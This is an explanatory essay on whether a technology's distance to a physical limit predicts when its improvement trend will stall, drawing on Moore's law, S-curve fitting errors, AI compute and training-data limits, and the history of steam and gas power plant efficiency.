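# Distance to a physical limit as a sign that a technology trend will stall

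## Trends, stalls and physical ceilings

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the company's cadence was "closer to 2½ years than two" (Fortune, 2015). Around the end of 2023 a later chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said at MIT that a doubling now took closer to three years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*, he denied that the trend was over and said Intel could build a chip with a trillion transistors by 2030, ten times as many as the largest chip had at the time.

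The figures so far fit two possibilities. The doubling time may settle at three years, or its lengthening may be the start of a stop. A forecaster could also look up how close transistors already are to the size of an atom. Whether knowing the distance to a physical limit improves a forecast, and by how much, is also a question for engines, crops, aircraft and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

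Density is still rising in newer figures, but in small steps. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, plans to start production of its A14 process in 2028 and expects it to fit over 20% more logic into a given area than its N2 process. At 20% a step, density takes almost four steps to double. The A13 process, which TSMC (2026) announced in April, saves another 6% of area. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop such a process and bring it to volume production (TrendForce, 2026).

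### Measures, trends and stalls

A performance measure is a single number that tracks how well a technology does one job, such as the top speed of an aircraft in kilometres per hour. A slowdown in one measure of a technology need not mean a slowdown in another. Gelsinger was counting transistors per chip, while TSMC's figures are for logic per unit of area. A manufacturer can raise the transistor count by making chips larger or stacking them, even if density hardly increases.

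A measure follows an exponential trend when it grows by the same percentage every year. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) treats this as the general pattern of long-run improvement and calls it the generalized Moore's law. Performance after t years is Q₀e^(kt), where Q₀ is the starting value and k is the technology's growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by k. Doubling every two years means growing about 41% a year, and doubling every three years means growing about 26%. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites measured rates for different technologies from 3.1% to 65% a year, which correspond to doubling times from about 23 years down to 17 months.

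*Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* also describes these rates as roughly constant over time. That seems to conflict with the record of stalls, which are long periods when a measure that had been improving steadily improves little or not at all. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) found 18 plateaus in eleven historical series, lasting 21 years on average. For example, the fuel efficiency of American farm tractors improved from 1920 to 1940, then stayed flat for the remaining 30 years of the data. The record temperature for superconductivity stopped rising in 1988 and did not rise again for 27 years. Part of the disagreement may be due to method, since fitting a single rate to a whole series averages out any pauses. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and ran no statistical test. Several plateaus were still under way when the data ended,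 so the true average may well be longer.

Forecasters often expect a slowing trend to follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, and then levels off at a ceiling. This was the most common type of growth curve in the forecasting studies that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviewed. The two usual forms, the logistic and Gompertz curves, have a fixed upper limit, which the forecaster must either estimate from the data or take from another source. Estimating it is harder because, as *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out, the fit becomes reliable only after most of the development has happened.

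### Slower growth and smaller gains

"Slowing" can mean a fall in the growth rate or a fall in the absolute gains, and the first can begin years before the second. For example, a measure that starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve towards a ceiling of 100 might nearly double in the first year. It would then grow by 76% in the fifth year, from 13.9 to 24.4, and by 44% in the seventh, from 39.3 to 56.4. The growth rate falls every year, but the annual gain rises until the seventh year, when it peaks at 17 points. It then shrinks, reaching 7 points in the tenth year.

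A growth rate can fall even when there is no ceiling. A measure that goes from 10 to 20 to 30 to 40 grows by 100%, then 50%, then 33%, and could keep rising by 10 forever.

The growth rate under Moore's law has slowed, but the number of transistors added each year can still be larger than before. At 26% a year, a chip design with 100 billion transistors gains 26 billion in the next year. At the old rate of 41%, one with 10 billion gained about 4 billion.

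The supply of computing power for AI shows the same thing on a shorter timescale. The research group Epoch AI tracks how much new capacity is added worldwide each quarter. These additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. The growth rate has dropped sharply, but the world still adds far more capacity each year than the year before. Epoch AI also saw some signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

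### What a physical ceiling is

A physical ceiling is the best value of a performance measure that physical law allows, under stated assumptions about the design. Four examples are standard:

- The Carnot bound says that an engine running on heat can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₁/T₂ of that heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of its cold and hot sides in kelvin; between 300 K and 900 K, that is two thirds.
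- For photosynthesis, Zhu, Long and Ort (2008), in *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy into biomass?*, calculated that plants can store at most 4.6% of the energy in sunlight if they use the C3 pathway, as wheat and rice do, and 6% if they use the C4 pathway, as maize does.
- Atomic dimensions limit how small a component can be, and Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, put the resulting maximum at about one device per nanometre, even for radical designs.
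- The speed of sound, about 1,060 km/h in the cold air at cruising altitude, limits ordinary airliners because drag climbs steeply as they approach it.

Some of these limits rest on much narrower assumptions than others. The Carnot bound applies to every heat engine, although an engineer can raise it by running the hot side hotter. The figures for photosynthesis assume a temperature of 30 °C and the carbon dioxide level of the time, 380 parts per million, and the C4 advantage disappears as that level nears 700. The speed of sound is the weakest physical limit of the four, since military aircraft routinely exceed it. It limits only aircraft that must avoid the extra drag.

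Markov separates fundamental limits from engineering obstacles, which apply to particular technologies and choices and which the chip industry has often found a way around. The distinction is useful, but many cases fall between the two. By 2014, the thinnest insulating layer in a transistor was only several atoms thick. The size of atoms limits how thin such a layer can be, but manufacturers avoided that limit by replacing the flat transistor with a different shape that allowed a thicker layer.

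A forecaster who knows the ceiling can divide it by present performance to get the headroom, then calculate how many more doublings fit within it.

### Test maxima, exhausted stocks and cost barriers

Discussions of AI often use the language of physical ceilings for other kinds of limit. The simplest example is the top score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models. A model cannot score above 100%, but the people who wrote the questions set that limit and can write harder ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models and found nearly half of them saturated, the older ones more often. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart and their scores are near the highest yet seen. If the scores bunch together well below any ceiling, they call it stagnation, which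 a new kind of model may end.

Akhtar and colleagues' index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the statistical noise in the scores. On a test of 10,000 questions with scores of 90% and 88%, the gap is less than half the assumed noise, and the index is about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assumed noise is large because the formula treats 10,000 questions as if they were 100. When the researchers used the full number of questions instead, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The figure of "nearly half" is therefore uncertain. It also describes only the tests, and models can keep improving after their scores level off at 97%.

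A trend can also stall because it uses up a finite stock, such as the human-written text used to train language models. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable public stock at around 300 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). The largest training sets then held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in about four years, which agrees with the paper's median date of 2028 (range 2026 to 2032). The size of the stock is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens for the text on all indexed web pages, before any correction for quality or reuse. At 2.4-fold annual growth, that sixteenfold range moves the date by only about three years.

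So the arithmetic for estimating when text will run short is much the same as for a physical ceiling. But text is an input, and models can still improve by other routes when it runs short. Villalobos and colleagues list machine-generated text, learning from other kinds of data and getting more out of each token. Similarly, running out of coal would not change the Carnot limit on the efficiency of heat engines.

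The last of these limits is cost. Physics may allow much more improvement than anyone can profitably pay for. Gelsinger said that the cost of a modern chip factory had risen from about $10 billion to about $20 billion in seven or eight years. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) bases the argument that the law is dead solely on cost, because the price of a given area of finished silicon is rising faster than the number of transistors on it. If the area costs 30% more and holds 20% more transistors, each transistor costs about 8% more than before, so cheaper transistors are no longer a reason to move to the next process, even though the process works.

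AI may face a cost barrier too. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow is growing about 23%. On those trends, spending overtook cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies can keep expanding only by drawing on reserves, borrowing or issuing shares, and how long they can do so depends on what investors expect to earn. A cost barrier can thus stop a trend far below any physical ceiling, but it is a much less fixed point for forecasters than a physical limit such as the size of an atom, because it can recede when demand rises or someone finds a cheaper method.

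### Two claims to test

The case for using physical ceilings to predict stalls in AI trends depends on the claim that, in technologies generally, closeness to a ceiling predicts a stall better than slowing growth alone does. It also depends on AI trends having a ceiling that is known well enough to use for prediction.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) combines past trends with a physical limit to forecast the progress of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. From data on 1,948 GPUs, the study found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all the progress between 2006 and 2021. It then extended both trends, but stopped the shrinking at a limit taken from the physics literature, with a hard boundary of 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom. It predicted a plateau beginning between 2027 and 2035. This forecast doesn't require GPUs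 to have already slowed down. But it assumes that transistors will shrink at their past pace until they hit the limit, and it leaves out chips built in layers and any successor to the present type of transistor, so the date could be wrong even if the boundary is exactly right.

People disagree about whether AI is near such a ceiling. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers (December 2025) argued that digital computing is close to its physical limits, that GPUs stopped improving meaningfully in performance per cost around 2018, and that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Much of his argument describes a cost barrier, though he calls the result a physical limit. He says that each further gain requires exponentially more resources, and that better chips used to offset this growth but no longer do, so costs now grow exponentially.

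A week later Dan Fu of the computing company Together AI replied that developers leave most of the power of existing chips unused. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he expects the next tenfold gain to come from designing software and hardware together. That would put the limit further away, but to estimate where it is, a forecaster needs a ceiling in the same units as the trend. The two main candidates are the irreducible loss of language models, which is the prediction error that would remain with unlimited model size and data, and the minimum energy a computation needs.

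## Why slowing growth alone does not locate a ceiling

Growth slows as it approaches a ceiling. A forecaster with perfect data and a known type of curve could calculate the ceiling from this slowdown, but ordinary data rarely allows it, because the slowdown stays small until few doublings remain, and estimates made before then tend to be too low.

### The logistic equation

The logistic curve follows this equation:

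dP/dt = r(1 − P/L) × P

The logistic equation is dP/dt = rP(1 − P/L), where P is performance, t is time, dP/dt is how fast performance is rising, and L is the ceiling. The early growth rate, r, is the rate at which performance would grow if there were no ceiling. Dividing both sides by P gives the proportional growth rate, r(1 − P/L). *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) calls the factor in brackets, which slows growth as P approaches L, the damping term.

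In logistic growth, the growth rate is still 99% of its early value when performance is at a hundredth of the ceiling, 90% at a tenth, and 50% at half. If the early rate is 40% a year, performance takes six years to climb from a hundredth to a tenth of the ceiling, while the growth rate falls only from 39.6% to 36%. Over the next five and a half years, the growth rate drops to 20% as performance reaches half the ceiling, leaving only one doubling.

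In principle, a forecaster can rearrange the formula to estimate the ceiling, but the estimate becomes accurate only as the technology nears that ceiling. If g is the present growth rate, the ceiling is P/(1 − g/r). At a tenth of the ceiling, the true value of g/r is 0.9, and the formula gives the correct ceiling of 10 times present performance. If the forecaster's figure for g/r is off by up to 0.05 in either direction, the estimate can fall anywhere from 6.7 to 20 times present performance. At half the ceiling, the same error gives a range of only 1.8 to 2.2 times.

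### Two curves that start alike

Suppose two technologies both stand at 1 today and are growing at a continuous rate of 40% a year, but one has a ceiling of 10 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. For both to grow at that rate now, r must be 44.4% for the first and just over 40% for the second. The table compares them with an exponential, which has no ceiling.

| Years from now | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
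|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 5.06 | 7.36 | 7.39 |
| 10 | 9.04 | 52.0 | 54.6 |

After three years the second technology is 12% ahead of the first. If each measurement can easily be 10% off, a forecaster cannot reliably tell which curve the data come from. Comparing growth rates does not help much either. In the third year the first technology grows at a continuous rate of 33% and the second at 40%, but a growth rate calculated from two such measurements is uncertain by about 14 percentage points. The gap is hard to miss after five years, but by then the first technology has passed half its ceiling.

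This example also assumes that the forecaster knows the curve is logistic. In a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls steadily from the start, but real growth need not slow this way. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow exponentially up to half the ceiling and slow down only after that. Below that point, even unlimited noiseless data could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. A physical limit may well affect growth this way, as Epoch AI assumed in its GPU forecast.

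Growth can also slow long before a technology nears its ceiling. Wagenvoort (2026), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, compared 120 historical records of technologies spreading. The curve that forecast them best has a growth rate of r[1 − (P/L)^(2/3)], where r is the early growth rate, P is the present level and L is the ceiling. When the technology reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to 78% of r. A forecaster who applied the logistic formula to that slowdown would put the ceiling at 4.6 times the present level, less than half its true height.

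### How far fitted ceilings miss

Wagenvoort measured the errors by simulating technologies with a known ceiling and checking whether standard fitting methods could recover it. The main simulations used series of 50 yearly observations, with an early growth rate of 30% a year and a small amount of random noise, and ran 10,000 series for each stage of growth. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times the true value, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.55 times the true value. The downward bias persisted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve.

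The estimates of the growth rate r were about right at every stage. Early data constrain r much better than the ceiling L, because a low ceiling with a slightly higher r fits them almost as well as a high ceiling with a slightly lower r. The two technologies in the table differ in this way. The fits also put the curve's halfway point too early, with a median estimate of seven years away when it was actually ten.

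These conditions were favourable because the fitting method assumed the same kind of noise that the simulation used. Wagenvoort also tried non-linear least squares, a common method that assumes a different kind. The median estimate at 5% was then closer to the true ceiling, at 0.7 times its value, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. Forecasters seldom know what kind of noise their data contain, so this hundredfold range is probably closer to what they usually face.

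The thesis proposes a correction based on the fact that growth rates come out about right:

1. Fit the real data and keep the estimated growth rate and noise level.
2. Use them to simulate many series with a known ceiling, stopping at different stages.
3. Fit the simulated series and record the average ratio of estimated to true ceiling at each stage.
4. Find the stage at which the simulated fits put the halfway point as far ahead as the real fit does, and divide the real estimate by the ratio for that stage.

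The correction divides the estimated ceiling by the ratio, so a ratio of 0.4 raises an estimate of 4,000 to 10,000. In the simulations, this brought the median estimate at 5% of the ceiling close to the true value, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times that value. Applied to solar power data from 1975 to 2024, the correction gave a forecast of world capacity growing from 1,852 gigawatts to about 9,000 by 2030. But the solar data were about five times as noisy as the main simulations, and the correction works less well with that much noise. It also requires the right noise model. A separate forecasting method in the thesis gives a 90% range of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year for solar output in 2050, a 36-fold spread.

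Earlier work had also found that fitted S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) describes 40,000 simulated logistic fits that Modis and Alain Debecker made for a 1994 paper. If the data cover about half the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the estimated ceiling is uncertain by about ±20% at 95% confidence. That is accurate enough to be useful, but by then only one doubling remains. Modis also warned that every fitting program tends to underestimate the ceiling, so he fitted the same data several times with different weights and kept the highest result. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which was within his stated margin of error.

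Sandberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in published forecasts. Early fits tend to place the bend close to the present, which for a logistic curve puts the ceiling at about twice the present level. One paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. By 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been at least ten times as many cases. Forecasts of peak oil were wrong for decades, although oil is certainly finite and the production data are good. The forecasters were right that there was a ceiling but did not know how high it was.

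Most of this evidence is about adoption or epidemics, and performance may behave differently. Adoption slows as fewer people are left to adopt, and its ceiling is sometimes obvious. Electric cars, for example, cannot exceed 100% of car sales. A performance measure has no such pool of remaining adopters, and its record values rise in jumps and never fall, unlike the random scatter in the simulations. The trade-off between r and L applies to any logistic curve, but the size of the errors in Wagenvoort's simulations may not carry over to engine efficiency or chip density.

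### Taking the ceiling from physics

If the data cannot determine the ceiling L, a forecaster can take it from physics and fit only the growth rate r and the timing. This also simplifies the mathematics, because once L is known, ln(P/(L − P)) rises linearly over time with slope r, and ordinary linear regression can estimate both.

Even a rough estimate of the ceiling is useful. In the earlier example, the technology with a ceiling of 10 reaches half of it in about 5 years, and the one with a ceiling of 1,000 takes about 17. If the first ceiling were really 20, the technology would reach the halfway point after 7 years. Doubling the ceiling adds only two years, whereas a fit to early data could leave the forecaster unsure whether the halfway point will come after 5 years or 17.

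The consultant Richard Foster popularised the S-curve among managers in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). One of its chapters presents the curve as a "new forecasting tool", according to MIT's course reading list *The Evolution of Markets and Patterns of Technology Changes*. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show Foster's curve levelling off at a physical limit, such as the power of the wind for sailing ships. The horizontal axis is effort, not time, so progress per year can fall because a company has cut its research budget, even when the limit is far away and progress per unit of effort is unchanged. The slides call the curve "not a magic forecasting tool" and describe it as applying within one physical "architecture", so a change of design can bring a new limit. Rebecca Henderson and Clayton Christensen later criticised Foster's approach using cases where engineers passed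 the expected limits.

R.J. van Wyk, a South African specialist in technology foresight, published *The Notion of Technological Limits* in 1985. In *Towards Technological Awareness and Wisdom*, van Wyk (2020) later summarised his approach, which sorts technologies into nine groups according to whether they process, transport or store matter, energy or information. Performance measures for each group follow S-curves, and a series of maps projects the groups towards their theoretical limits. He had worked on about twenty foresight projects for companies and research institutes, of which four were highly successful, six were mediocre and ten failed. He blamed the failures on the lack of a shared framework for thinking about technology. The projects covered much more than limits, so their record does not test whether using physical ceilings improves forecasts.

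According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), Joseph Martino, who wrote the textbook *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making*, wanted forecasters to consider economic, managerial, political and social conditions as well as technology. The same report describes fitting S-curves to past data as a way to judge when a product is nearing maturity. The simulations give reason to doubt that practice.

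Sandberg and colleagues support the use of outside knowledge. They mention a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling, but would consider trusting it only if the ceiling comes from independent evidence. They also tested the fitting method on five noisy points from the first quarter or so of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because they assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value.

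Even a ceiling estimated independently of the growth curve can be the wrong one for a forecast. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, but in a simple model where each case infects two others, the population reaches herd immunity once half of it has been infected. Similarly, a technology may level off far below what physics allows. Some figures that look like physical ceilings are also estimated by fitting a curve. The irreducible loss of language models, for example, usually comes from such a fit, so it may have the same kinds of errors as other fitted ceilings.

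### The case for a plain exponential

Some forecasters conclude that it is better to project a trend forward without a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential must end, but argues that people usually predict the end too soon. Its examples include United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off, and official forecasts that repeatedly showed the growth of solar power stopping. In both cases, the trend continued.

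The main example is a forecast about AI. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR had found that time horizons were growing exponentially. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They found that the curve had already passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches that point at half its ceiling, so the fit implied that time horizons would never rise above twice the curve's value on that date.

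The logistic curve fitted by Ge and colleagues had an average squared error less than a tenth of the exponential's. But they had chosen the curve to minimise that error, while METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that the data alone could not rule out either pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR's chart still showed an exponential increase when it ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. The paper also questions how well time horizons measure capability.

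Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason why a trend can outlast such a bend. They modelled AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for step-by-step reasoning. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last one bends. On this view, further exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs, so a forecaster who sees one component level off still has to judge whether a new one will follow.

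Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands well. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In the version Astral Codex Ten uses, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/(7 + t) chance of lasting another t years. By this formula, the growth of AI since 2019 has a 22% chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting another seven.

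The examples make a persuasive case against relying on fitted bends, but they include only forecasts that were too pessimistic. A forecaster who had extended an exponential just before any of AI Impacts' 18 plateaus would have been too optimistic. The size of the error depends on the forecast's time horizon. In the earlier example, if a forecaster follows the usual bias and puts the ceiling at twice the present level, the forecast for three years ahead is 1.83. That is 38% too low if the true ceiling is 10 and 45% too low if it is 1,000. The plain exponential is at most 12% too high over the same period, but over ten years it is six times too high if the ceiling is 10.

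Astral Codex Ten prefers to rely on an understanding of the process where one is available, and says that a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, a type of jet engine. So the dispute is mainly about ceilings that come from curve fitting. Unlike Lindy's law, a known ceiling sets a latest date by which the trend must end. If a technology improved at a continuously compounded 40% a year and its ceiling were 10 times its present level, it would reach the ceiling in under six years, so the trend could not have an even chance of lasting seven more years. With a ceiling of 1,000 times the present level, the same trend could run for 17 years, and the physical limit would help little in predicting the next seven.

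## Measuring the distance to a ceiling: heat engines and photosynthesis

The latest date by which a trend must end depends on its doubling time and its headroom, the ratio of the ceiling to present performance. For a measure such as fuel use, where lower is better, headroom is present use divided by the lowest possible use. The base-2 logarithm of the headroom is the number of doublings remaining, so:

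latest date = today + log₂(headroom) × doubling time

A technology at a thousandth of its ceiling has ten doublings left. If it doubles every two years, the trend can last 20 more years at most. It may end much sooner, since other problems, such as a shortage of money or a weak alloy, can stop it.

A tenfold error in estimating the ceiling shifts the date by about 3.3 doubling times (log₂ 10). In this example, the trend could last 27 years if the ceiling were ten times higher than the forecaster thought, and 13 years if it were ten times lower. The shift is less than five years for a technology that improves by 65% a year, but about 75 years for one that improves by 3.1% a year.

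Errors in estimating the ceiling matter far more when little headroom is left. A technology with a headroom of 1.5 has 0.58 doublings remaining. If the ceiling is 20% lower than estimated, the headroom is 1.2 and only 0.26 doublings remain, so the trend has less than half the time the forecaster expected.

### Tight and loose limits

Markov distinguishes tight limits on computing, which practical machines can approach, from loose ones, which are too far away to constrain anything yet. He cites two bounds, derived from basic physics, that would allow Moore's law to continue for 150 and 600 years. At one doubling every two years, 150 years is 75 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 4 × 10²². A tenfold error in that ceiling would change the date of reaching it by less than seven years. The date would be of little use either way, because in the chip industry's own roadmap at the time, Moore's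 law had only 10 to 20 years left, for technical and economic reasons. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is also loose for present chips.

Markov considers reasonably tight limits rare. His main example is Fisher's 1988 bound for computers with many processors working in parallel. Processors take up room, and signals between them cannot travel faster than light, so adding more of them eventually stops helping. Ignoring constant factors, a job that takes one processor a trillion steps needs at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 on a three-dimensional machine, however many processors are used.

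Engines and crops are much closer to their limits than computers are to the loose bounds on computation. Many reach at least about a third of their theoretical maximum, so how that maximum is defined matters a lot.

### The Carnot bound and engines at full power

The Carnot bound follows from the law that total entropy never falls. When an amount of heat Q leaves a hot source at temperature Th, the source loses entropy equal to Q/Th. Work carries no entropy, so the engine has to pass at least that much entropy to its cold side. If the cold side is at temperature Tc, the engine must release at least Q × Tc/Th of heat there. Only the rest, a fraction 1 − Tc/Th of the original heat, can become work. With steam at 600 °C (873 K) and surroundings at 27 °C (300 K), at least 34 of every 100 joules become waste heat, so the ceiling on efficiency is about 66%.

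An engine that reached the Carnot bound would produce no power. Heat flows into the steam only if the steam is cooler than the source, but any such temperature difference wastes some of the heat's capacity to do work. In 1975 the physicists Curzon and Ahlborn calculated how efficient an engine would be at its maximum power instead. A simplified version of their model puts all the resistance to heat flow on the hot side:

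1. Heat enters the working fluid at a rate proportional to Th − T, where T is the fluid's temperature.
2. The engine turns a fraction 1 − Tc/T of this heat into work, so its power is proportional to (Th − T)(1 − Tc/T).
3. The power is greatest when T = √(Th × Tc).
4. At that temperature, the efficiency is 1 − √(Tc/Th).

For maximum power with the same 873 K and 300 K, the fluid should be at 512 K, which gives an efficiency of about 41%. This is much closer to what power stations achieve than the Carnot bound is, but it is not a strict limit, because operators do not have to run an engine for maximum power. In the same model, keeping the fluid at 700 K raises the efficiency to 57% but reduces the power by a third. The owner could recover that power by making the heat exchanger about 50% larger.

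At least one power plant exceeds the Curzon–Ahlborn efficiency. *Steam Turbine* (Gülen, 2021) describes a Danish unit, Nordjylland 3, that turns 47% of its fuel's energy into electricity with steam at 582 °C. For steam at that temperature and surroundings at 15 °C, the formula gives 42%.

### One power station, several ceilings

The Carnot bound for a single power station depends on which temperature counts as the hot one. Gülen analyzed a coal plant that converts 42.3% of its fuel's energy into electricity. The table compares that efficiency with the Carnot bound for three choices of hot temperature, again with surroundings at 15 °C.

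| Hot temperature | Carnot bound | Headroom | Doublings remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame, 1,950 °C | 87.0% | 2.06 | 1.04 |
| Hottest steam, 595 °C | 66.8% | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| Average while the steam takes in heat, 402 °C | 57.3% | 1.35 | 0.44 |

The average is well below 595 °C because the boiler heats the water gradually. An engineer who must keep the present steam cycle can gain at most 35%, and only with a perfect boiler, turbine and pumps. Using the heat at flame temperature would allow twice as much electricity per tonne of coal, but the plant would need metals that could contain steam at nearly 2,000 °C. All three ceilings are correct, but each rests on a different assumption about what the engineer can change.

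Gülen concludes that steam turbines have reached a plateau. In this plant, the turbine and generator already deliver 85% of what a perfect engine would get from heat at the average temperature. In his table of future designs, however, a plant with steam at 700 °C reaches 51.3% efficiency, against a ceiling of 60.3% for its average temperature. That plant would have to achieve 85% of its ceiling after all losses, compared with 74% for the present one. Most of the projected gain therefore comes from smaller losses, which fits poorly with his view that further reductions would be small and very expensive.

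### The plateau in steam-plant efficiency

Thomas Edison's first power station, in 1882, converted 2.5% of its fuel's energy into electricity (Hirsh and Sovacool, *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*). The best American coal plant reached 8% in 1900 and 40% in 1960 (Yeh and Rubin, 2007, *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves*). Between those years, the best plant's efficiency doubled about every 26 years.

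Gordon (1990), in *Electric Utility Generating Equipment*, found that the efficiency of new American power plants rose from 21.7% in 1948 to 32.6% in 1963, then did not increase over the next 22 years. AI Impacts dates the stall to 1960.

In 1960 a forecaster could have used the Carnot bound for steam at 600 °C, about 66%, to calculate that the best plants had 0.7 doublings of efficiency left. At the past rate, the trend had to end by about 1979. A ceiling of 57%, based on the average steam temperature, would have moved the date up to 1973, and one based on the flame temperature would have delayed it to 1989. These dates are approximate, partly because American figures use a broader definition of the energy in fuel, which can make the same plant look up to a tenth less efficient than in Gülen's figures. The forecaster would have known that the trend had little time left, but the best plants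 stopped improving immediately, at least 13 years before any of these dates.

A forecaster in 1900 would have calculated a different ceiling, because the hottest steam was then about 260 °C, which gives a Carnot bound of 44%. If the forecaster had known the future doubling time, the formula would have put the latest date for a stall at 1963. The stall came at almost exactly that time, but this was a coincidence, because engineers had by then raised the steam temperature by more than 300 °C, which raised the ceiling. The Carnot bound for a given steam temperature is a conditional limit, one that holds only while some feature of the design stays fixed.

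Metals were one reason for the stall. Gordon explains that the frontier depended on the temperature and pressure boilers could withstand, which better steel alloys had been raising. In the 1960s American utilities began buying many supercritical plants, which run at pressures so high that water and steam are no longer distinct. Yeh and Rubin report that the metal in their boiler tubes suffered fatigue and slowly deformed, while deposits from the boiler walls damaged the turbines. These plants made up 63% of new installations from 1970 to 1974, but utilities had almost abandoned the design by the early 1980s.

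The other reasons were mainly economic. Hirsh and Sovacool call the result "technological stasis" and say managers preferred less efficient plants because they broke down less often. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year before 1973 to 2.4% afterwards. This favoured smaller plants, where supercritical equipment was less cost-effective. New pollution controls also used some of each plant's energy.

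Cheap fuel probably explains only part of the stall. By Gordon's figures, coal became cheaper relative to other prices between 1957 and 1967, which weakened the case for saving it. Over the next ten years its price rose 8–9% a year faster than general inflation, yet American plants still did not become more efficient, because higher fuel prices could not fix the unreliable boilers.

Manufacturers in Europe and Japan, where coal cost more, kept developing supercritical plants. According to Yeh and Rubin, the best of these plants had reached 42–44% efficiency by the 1990s. They divide the history into rapid growth from 1940 to 1960, maturity until 1970, a plateau until 1990 and then renewed progress. The stall was temporary, but the recovery was small. Going from 40% to 44% raised efficiency by a tenth, whereas it had grown fivefold in the 60 years before 1960. The nearby ceiling limited how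 much efficiency could improve after the stall, but it did not determine when the stall began or ended.

### Combined-cycle gas turbines

Larger gains came from switching to a different type of engine. A gas turbine sends combustion gas directly through its blades instead of passing the heat through boiler walls into steam. The gas enters the newest turbines at about 1,700 °C, which corresponds to a Carnot bound of 85%. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust, still at around 650 °C, makes steam for a second turbine.

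If the gas turbine converts 43% of the fuel's energy to electricity and the steam equipment converts 38% of the remaining 57%, their combined efficiency is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.38, or about 65%. The plant's own pumps and fans reduce this to about 64%.

A combined-cycle gas plant at Bouchain in France set an efficiency record of 62.22% in 2016, and Nishi-Nagoya in Japan later reached 63.08%, according to GE, which made both turbines. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* lists the current record as 64.18%, at Keadby in England, verified in May 2024. In the United States, gas plants have become more efficient since 2001 while coal plants have become slightly less so, according to EconoTimes' *US energy agency finds gas power plants have become more efficient* (2026).

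From 2016 to 2024 the efficiency record rose by about two percentage points, which was faster than GE's norm that a 1% gain usually takes ten years of development. Even at this pace, efficiency would take about 175 years to double. The 85% bound is only 1.3 times the record, which leaves room for 0.4 doublings, but by the formula the trend could still continue for another 70 years. When a technology is already improving very slowly, a nearby ceiling does not mean that the trend must end soon. The ceiling is more useful as a limit on the total remaining gain, which here is at most a third of the current record.

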